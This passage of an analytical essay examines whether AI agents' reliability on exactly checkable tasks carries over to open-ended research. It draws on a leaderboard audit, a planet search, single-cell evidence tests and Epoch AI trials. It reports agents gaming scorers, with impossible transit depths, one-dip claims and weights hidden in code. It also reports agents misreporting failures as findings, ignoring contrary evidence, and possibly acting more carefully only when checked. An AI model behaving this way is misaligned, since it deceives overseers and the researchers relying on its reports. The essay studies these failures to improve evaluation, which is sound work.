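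Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that n-gram backoff is the clear exception and improved even competitive entries. This conclusion, or at least the size of the effect, is probably wrong. Every entry in the smaller group scored below 1.10, so if those with n-gram backoff scored 0.080 lower on average than the others, they must have averaged below 1.02. OpenAI never accepted a score below 1.0565. The group must therefore contain many scores that OpenAI didn't accept, and n-gram caches were the best-known way to get an invalid score.

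Dropping scores below 0.9 removes only the most extreme cases. Before reporting 0.2722, Idan3011 reported 0.9784, 0.9408 and 0.9393, which would all pass that filter. The byte mixture is doubtful for the same reason, since cocohearts, who maintained the leaderboard for OpenAI, lists such entries among the invalid or conditional ones. The 95% confidence interval for n-gram backoff, 0.06 to 0.10, covers only chance variation between entries, so it doesn't resolve these doubts.

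The final record used a valid form of n-gram prediction. But that record beat the previous one by only 0.0011, and the two differed in other ways too.

Even when the scores are valid, data like these can't show what caused an improvement, because entrants changed several things at once and inherited others. The twelve most common techniques appear in 222 different combinations among the 429 entries, which helps, but some are so common that there are few entries without them for comparison. Paudel and Sheshappanavar say that only controlled reruns, with one technique switched on or off, would settle the question. These would be affordable. Testing a full model and twelve versions, each with one technique removed, would take 130 runs of about 20 minutes if each used ten seeds. At roughly $26 an hour, the rate for one participant's rerun, the total would be a little over $1,100, though some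 versions would need retuning to fit into 16 MB.

### Records smaller than the noise

The written rule required a new record to beat the old one by 0.005 nats per token, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. A nat is 1.44 bits, and for the late entries 0.005 nats per token is about 0.0023 bits per byte. The p-value is the probability of results at least this good if the entry did not truly beat the record by that margin.

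In practice, cocohearts applied a cutoff of p < 0.25 and tested only whether the new entry was better at all. At that cutoff, an exact copy of the current record has up to a one in four chance of becoming the new one. These are the last eight records on the boards that OpenAI published in April and OpenAI updated in May:

| Score | Gain over previous record | p-value listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0645 | 0.0010 | 0.063 |
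| 1.0634 | 0.0011 | none |
| 1.0614 | 0.0020 | none |
| 1.0611 | 0.0003 | 0.188 |
| 1.0594 | 0.0017 | 0.034 |
| 1.0586 | 0.0008 | 0.063 |
| 1.0576 | 0.0010 | 0.011 |
| 1.0565 | 0.0011 | 0.014 |

None of them met the written rule on size, and none of the listed p-values is below 0.01.

The 1.0611 entry shows how much scores vary between runs. Its entrant, codemath3000, submitted three runs, and another participant added three more. The six scores range from 1.0597 to 1.0621. This spread of 0.0024 is eight times the entry's lead over the previous record, which was 0.0003. Even two runs with the same seed, 42, differed by 0.0002. The organisers first left the entry out because its p-value was 0.325, then let it in after codemath3000 pointed to the extra runs.

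If two entries both vary this much and one is truly better by 0.001, an 80% chance of showing the difference at p < 0.01 requires about 20 runs of each. A true gap of 0.0004 requires nearly 130 runs of each, while most entrants submitted three runs.

The overall progress is still real. The score fell by 0.0090 from 1.0655, the record before these eight, which is almost ten times the standard deviation between runs. But the data can't establish how much each step contributed, which someone comparing agents would want to know.

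An accepted entry therefore proves less than a valid adder, which shows that a model of its size can add. The entry shows only that one training recipe reached about this score on this text and this hardware. When another participant reran the 1.0576 entry (simonbissonnette, 2026), the average was 1.0583. Two of the rerun's three seeds had been used in the original, and both scored worse the second time. The rerun still beat the previous record of 1.0586, but by much less.

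### One evaluation set for everyone

All the entrants repeatedly measured their models on the same public text and submitted what scored best, so some of the submitted scores were lucky. The guide discouraged trying many seeds and submitting the luckiest, but it explicitly allowed tuning settings across many runs, which can have a similar effect.

The entrant andrewbaggio1 objected to the final record in a comment on cocohearts (2026), *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*, saying that codemath3000 had filed six variants minutes before the deadline, finished the runs afterwards and kept the best one. Codemath3000 replied that six planned variants were far too few for noise to produce a winner.

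If six equally good variants had the same run-to-run variation as the 1.0611 entry and were each averaged over three runs, the best would look about 0.0007 better than it is. Codemath3000 had a separate reason to close three of the six, because other people had trouble reproducing the model they were based on. The best of the remaining three would still look about 0.0005 better than it is. The record's lead was 0.0011, so luck in the choice could account for a large part of it, though probably not all. The listed p-value of 0.014 doesn't account for picking the best variant.

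Repeated use of these 50,000 documents can also fit the recipes themselves to the documents' quirks. More runs on the same text can't detect this, but scoring the leading models on fresh FineWeb documents would, and it would take only evaluation time. A tester checking an adder can draw new pairs of numbers.

Evaluation text can also end up in the training data by accident. One late entry, with a score of 1.0567, used a data script whose default setting kept only the first 10,000 evaluation documents out of training. The other 40,000, or 80% of the evaluation set, went into the training data. The leak was not apparent from the score. Codemath3000's record entry used the same training code on clean data, with one setting changed, and scored slightly better, so the leak may have made little difference in a ten-minute run.

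### What review costs

OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days, too many for people to read them all, so it built a reviewer based on its Codex agent to flag entries for people to check. For the final audit, cocohearts used several Codex graders in parallel to review 192 pull requests. The audit initially accepted the entry with the leaked documents. Another participant noticed the leak in the first line of a training log, which listed 1,499 data files where the clean dataset has 80.

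Rerunning code is expensive too. The three-seed rerun of the 1.0576 entry took two and a half hours on eight H100s and cost about $66, while testing a tiny adder can take less than a minute on an ordinary processor. OpenAI says it reproduced every entry on its record leaderboard. At that price, rerunning all 2,000 submissions would have cost around $130,000. Reruns would also have confirmed RoyiRa's score of 0.1003 every time. To find the fault, someone had to read the code and know that the probabilities had to add up to 1.

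## Does reliability on exact problems carry over to open-ended research?

The Infinity Machine, the system behind the 5-parameter adder, also worked on two problems whose answers no program could check exactly. Ganesan had it search telescope data for new planets and try to design a better small language model. Because the same agents worked on both kinds of problem, this is the closest comparison available between them.

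### The same agents without an exact checker

The planet search used data from TESS, a NASA space telescope that records how the brightness of stars changes over time. A planet passing in front of its star causes a slight dip in brightness, but so do many other things. The agents searched the records of about 17,000 stars and submitted lists of dips. Nobody knows which of these stars have undiscovered planets, so there was no answer key. Instead, a program called the referee remeasured each dip and compared it with catalogues of known objects.

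Agents exploited the first version of the referee by claiming dips 500% to 1,200% deep. These were glitches in the data, since a planet can't block more than 100% of a star's light. The agents also submitted about 90 pairs of stars that eclipse each other, which are easy to find. After Ganesan added physical limits, an agent wrote in its notebook that claims with only one or two dips were uncapped and would earn extra credit. It submitted 240 claims with one dip and 39 with two. Ganesan then required at least three dips, and rewrote the referee twice more, once after finding false signals by hand and once to fix a bug that no agent had exploited.

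The final referee accepted 47 of 60 known candidates from one list and 30 of 49 known planets from another, so it would miss many real planets. It accepted none of 80 random fake claims, which is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 3.7%. Claims that an agent selects because they look convincing are harder to reject than random ones.

After four sessions and about $58, one candidate was left, a red dwarf about 95 light years away that dims by 0.3% for just under an hour every 5.3 days. If a planet causes this, it is about 1.6 times as wide as Earth. Ganesan fitted the timing to two periods of observation and used it to predict dips in two later periods that hadn't been used to select the candidate. In 400 runs of the analysis without a real signal, the predictions did this well about 0.2% of the time, which is roughly three sigma. That is one run at most, so the true rate could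 be around 1%. A faint neighbouring star or a pair of eclipsing stars could also produce the dips, so even a much smaller p-value wouldn't confirm a planet.

The language-model task had a clearer target. The agents had to design a model with at most 20 million parameters that predicts web text better than GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million. GPT-2 scores 1.0658 bits per byte on this text, and the starting solution scored 1.3376. To prevent shortcuts, the scorer trained every design from its code on one billion tokens. The first session reached 1.2868, mostly by adjusting the training recipe. Ganesan then replaced the strategies, and the second session reached 1.2716 with a design that uses four blocks of weights twice each. Together, the two sessions closed 24% of the gap between the starting solution and GPT-2 before the cloud account reached its spending limit.

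That score comes from a single training run, but the improvement of 0.066 is probably real, since six runs of one Parameter Golf entry differed by at most 0.0024. The 24% is harder to interpret because nobody has shown that a model of this size can reach the target after only a billion tokens of training.

On the exact problems, the same agents beat published records in quantum information for less than $20 per problem. They also gamed the scorer less often, doing so in three of 78 runs. Five of the other 26 runs succeeded under versions of the planet referee that later turned out to be exploitable.

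This is suggestive, but besides how exactly a program can check them, the tasks differ in difficulty, cost, available strategies and how much help Ganesan gave. Ganesan had also picked several of the exactly checkable tasks because they looked suited to automated search. If the telescope data contain no new planets that the referee could recognise, a perfect agent would have found none either.

A controlled comparison would keep the task fixed and change only whether agents can check their answers. For example, an experimenter could add artificial planets to real star data and give half the agents a program that reveals whether each claim is correct. The other half would have to judge for themselves. Since the experimenter knows where the planets are, they could easily compare the number of false claims in the two groups' final reports.

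A later chip-design project falls between the two kinds of problem. The agents redesigned a small circuit for multiplying matrices, and the evaluation program required every output to be exactly right. It scored designs by their energy per operation, estimated by simulation. The agents cut this from 578.9 to 128.8 femtojoules, and a hidden workload gave nearly the same result. However, the final design works only if the surrounding hardware loads the weights in exactly eight clock cycles, as the test does. A different chip might not do this, and the score would not reflect the problem.

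### Correct answers that ignore the data

An adder that gets thousands of random sums right must be computing them somehow. A correct answer to a scientific question is weaker evidence that the agent worked it out, because the agent may have known the answer before opening the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens.

The researchers used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they edited the data files in three ways. One edit shuffled the data without changing the evidence, another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the last reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. They confirmed each edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance. The same agents then answered each question with every version of the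 files.

Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if it is correct on the original data and the agent also responds properly to two altered versions of it. When the evidence is missing, the agent must change its answer or say that the data can't settle the question. When the evidence is reversed, it must switch to the option the data now support.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded |
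|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it, but only 41% of their answers were both correct and grounded in evidence. Random variation explains little of this, since shuffling the data changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

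For one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing, chose it anyway because it had ruled out the other options, and received full marks on the benchmark. Only 35% of the Claude runs with missing evidence reported that the data couldn't settle the question, and 84% of those still gave the original answer.

This is partly due to the multiple-choice format, which forces the agent to pick an answer. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the credit for unsupported answers fell by more than half, and accuracy on the original data didn't change.

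The format doesn't explain why the Claude agents kept the original answer in 30% of the runs with reversed evidence, where the data did support one of the options. A good biologist might also distrust a file that contradicts well-established facts, but would presumably mention the conflict, which the agents didn't do in most of these runs.

Prior knowledge seems to be the main cause. Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the ten questions about genes with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed the evidence when it was reversed rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data well enough, but when they recognised the gene, they often didn't change their answer to fit the analysis.

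Adding an AI judge didn't solve the problem. Zhang and Li gave judges the original answer key and a condensed record of each agent's work. When one run followed reversed evidence and another ignored it, the judges preferred the one that ignored it almost nine times in ten. Asking the judges to grade the use of evidence instead of agreement with the key largely reversed this preference. Even then, a judge can't tell from one run how the agent would have responded to different data.

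These are only 18 questions, and published studies had already answered them. On new questions, agents would have less to recall. But researchers usually want help in fields where a lot is already known, so a real analysis will often contain both familiar and surprising results.

### Good predictions and poor explanations

An agent can also use the data well and still misunderstand what it found. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 partly solved problems from fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and fusion research. Each agent received puzzling observations, a simulator for running experiments, one graphics processor and up to four hours. It had to submit a working model of the phenomenon and an explanation in words.

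Geng and colleagues scored the models on how well they predicted new data. Two AI judges then checked whether each explanation was consistent with basic facts of the field and whether it could answer questions that experts had written about the problem. The experts wrote 306 questions in total.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered | Problems where the explanation failed a basic check |
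|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the human scientists' models but explained much less. (The abstract says that agents surpassed people on prediction, but on average they were slightly behind.)

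The comparison favours the humans because their row represents the published knowledge on each problem, which took far longer than four hours to produce, and many of the insight questions come from the same research. An agent that discovered something different but equally valuable would get no credit for it.

Experts who read some of the experiment logs also found that agents had failed basic checks. These mistakes have nothing to do with the choice of questions and are harder to excuse. In a study of how worms forage, an agent adjusted the strength of a connection between neurons until the output matched the data, then presented this fit as the explanation. In a fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that one of its results might be a numerical artefact, but didn't run the simple test that would have shown whether it was. A fusion expert considered its work on that problem closer to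 a master's student's than a researcher's, although it was the best submission the expert had reviewed.

On two problems, telling Fable 5.1 that a good explanation should be useful for future research raised the insight part of its score by 10.0 and 7.9 points. Giving it the insight questions in advance, which nobody could do in real research, raised that part by 32.5 and 15.8 points. Some of the gap therefore comes from the agent aiming at the wrong goal.

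Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, scored written explanations against a known truth. They took causal mechanisms from published papers and used them to generate results for the conditions in unrelated scientific datasets. They disguised the labels so that an agent couldn't rely on having memorised the paper. The agent analysed part of the data and described the mechanism in words. A separate language model, given only this description, then predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed.

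There were 120 easy and 180 hard tasks. The best agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and a library of scientific instructions.

| Description given to the predicting model | Correct predictions, easy tasks | Correct predictions, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent's explanation | 64.9% | 50.8% |
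| Mechanism from a mismatched description | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |

Xie and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, based on the accuracy of a simple statistical method that looks at one factor at a time. On easy tasks, this method was right 70% to 90% of the time, better than the best agent's 64.9%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because the simple method makes predictions directly, while the agent's explanation has to pass through another model. Even the true mechanism scores only 87.6% when passed through that model, and the agent's score is 74% of that figure. On hard tasks, where the simple method was right at most 40% of the time, the agent did better, so it had found some of the interactions between factors.

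The agents also missed useful patterns in their data. In a trial on 40 tasks, giving them a summary of how the results varied across conditions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, although the summary contained no new observations. Asking agents to keep structured notes on their own findings raised it by only about two points.

### Tests on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested agents on tasks that its staff do regularly. Its reviewers graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

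One of the mistakes resembles a problem with the trained adders, where designers treated a failed run as evidence about what was possible. In a pilot experiment on other language models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its code ran and its numbers were correct, but it wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November, in which none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for using self-review when no other checker is available.

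Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A 17-point gap would be surprising if benchmark performance carried over evenly to this kind of work.

These tests come from one employer with its own preferences. They also understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that the models can already do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In the November tests, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

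### The case for transfer

Exact problems and open-ended research involve much of the same daily work. In both, an agent has to understand a problem, search for approaches, write code, find bugs and report what happened. An agent that can't do these things on an adder is unlikely to manage them on telescope data, and getting better at one kind of research should usually help with the other.

The EurekaBench results give some support to the idea that reliability on exact problems carries over to open-ended research. Among the seven agents Geng and colleagues tested, those with better predictions also tended to answer more insight questions, with a correlation of 0.64. But with only seven agents, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance.

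Honest reporting can carry over too. The agent that exploited the planet referee described its plan in its notebook, much as the agent that hid weights in an adder's code had listed them as a review risk. In both cases, anyone who read the notes could have found the problem before looking at the scores. A separate reviewing agent also caught a date that was off by 1,000 days in the first report on the planet candidate.

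The most impressive argument that this reliability carries over comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models because they couldn't multiply reliably. In early December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a whole year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. Exact checking is therefore useful for far more than small puzzles.

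These results also required more than searching through many candidates until one passed a test. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described two of OpenAI's solutions as "deeply creative". The solutions applied a technique from his papers to two problems he considers very far apart. The ability to apply an idea to distant problems ought to help in other sciences.

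But mathematics is a special case, because a proof can be checked on its own. Once a computer has checked every step, it doesn't matter how the agent found the proof or whether its notes are accurate. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that agents can have deep ideas when a checker filters out the bad ones, but much weaker evidence about what they would report without the checker.

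OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October offers limited evidence on how reliable AI is in open-ended research. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the 372 and repaired 14 others. If all 17 were among the roughly 216 results without a complete Lean proof, about 8% of those had a known fault. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. A withdrawal rate of around 1% is low, but four days isn't long enough for experts to read hundreds of difficult papers.

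A Lean proof establishes the statement that someone wrote in Lean, which may differ from the original problem, so people still have to check that the two match. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet done so.

### The case against transfer

In an adder contest, the organisers have already chosen the question, defined success and designed trials that need few resources. Much of the difficulty of open-ended research lies in making these choices, and agents' results on adders are little evidence of how well they make them.

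Choosing a question is the hardest of these to test because nearly every evaluation supplies the question. The closest evidence is from Epoch, where agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

Noise makes it harder to know whether a result is real. We can check whether an adder gets 57 + 45 right, but the planet candidate may be impossible to settle without new observations. A search through thousands of stars is also more likely to turn up something interesting by chance. Someone has to keep track of how many signals the search considered, because an agent that reports only its best one will mislead people even if every number in its report is correct.

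Many mechanisms can fit the same observations, so an agent trying to explain what caused them has to look for an experiment that would distinguish between the mechanisms. In EurekaBench, agents often stopped once they had a good fit. The same problem occurs in exact tasks, where designers of trained adders misexplained models that added correctly. An exact task can contain an open-ended question, such as how a model works, and both agents and people can answer it wrongly without losing points.

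An agent has fewer chances to correct its mistakes when trials are slow or use up scarce materials. Ganesan's agents could test millions of circuits a second, but a biologist may have one set of samples and a few weeks of laboratory time.

There may not even be an accepted standard of success, and an agent can't learn much from its score if the people who build a test can't agree on the right answer. Zhang and Li started with 22 single-cell questions that the data could in principle settle, but dropped four because the original data didn't support the official answer. Experts who reviewed work from EurekaBench thought some of the AI judges' marks were too generous.

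A checker also helps the agent during the work, which may be the most important difference. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, found that the best agents of the time completed about 70% of the individual steps in a research project, but at most 5% of whole projects. If a project has ten independent steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it gets them all right with probability

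0.7^10 = 2.8%

Suppose an exact checker now tests every step and lets the agent try up to three times. The chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.3^3, or 97.3%, and the chance of completing the project rises to 76%. The agent looks far more reliable, though its skill hasn't changed. Without the checker, it would again finish about one project in 36. Today's agents are much better than those of 2025, but the same arithmetic applies to the errors they still make.

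Some of the evidence against transfer is weaker than it looks. The open-ended tasks may be harder than the exact ones, in which case a low score would be weak evidence that checkability matters. Time limits also differed, with agents given four hours in EurekaBench and 30 minutes in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Performance also varies among exact tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 points on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Programs can check much of the work in both fields, so part of the apparent failure to transfer from exact to open-ended work may be ordinary variation between subjects.

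The experiment with disguised gene names avoids most of these objections. The questions, data and agents stayed the same, and only the agents' ability to recognise the genes changed. The agents were nearly as accurate on the benchmark with either set of names, but they followed reversed evidence far more often when they couldn't rely on memory. This is good evidence that a high score can hide a specific kind of unreliability, at least on this set of questions.

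### Warnings, ability and unchecked work

A failure on an exact task can be a useful warning, depending on what went wrong. An agent that can't find a smaller adder may have reached a hard problem. But an agent that moves weights into the code and reports a lower parameter count, or describes a broken experiment as a discovery, will probably behave similarly where mistakes are harder to catch. Ganesan's agents exploited both kinds of scorer, though the rate of exploitation on one task doesn't predict the rate on another.

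Success on an exact task is good evidence of ability. A valid 5-parameter adder shows that the agent could produce one, with whatever help it had. It is also reasonable to expect the agent to help with the well-defined parts of a larger project, as Epoch found with coding and data analysis.

Success on exact problems is much weaker evidence than failure about how reliable an agent is where no checker exists. Suppose half of all agents are careful and misreport a result on an exact task 1% of the time, while the other half are careless and misreport 20% of the time. One misreport raises the probability that an agent is careless from 50% to 95%, but one accurate report lowers it only to 45%. It takes 14 accurate reports in a row to bring it below 5%.

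Suppose careless agents take more care when they expect someone to check, so they misreport only 2% of exact results. Bringing the probability below 5% would then take about 290 accurate reports in a row. If they behave exactly like careful agents whenever they expect a check, no number of accurate reports would lower it.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a long record on adders may be almost useless for judging unchecked work. Better evidence would come from tasks where the experimenter knows the answer but the agent can't confirm it, such as star data with artificial planets or files with reversed evidence. These tests need enough variety that an agent can't recognise them, and experimenters can build them only for questions whose answers are already known.
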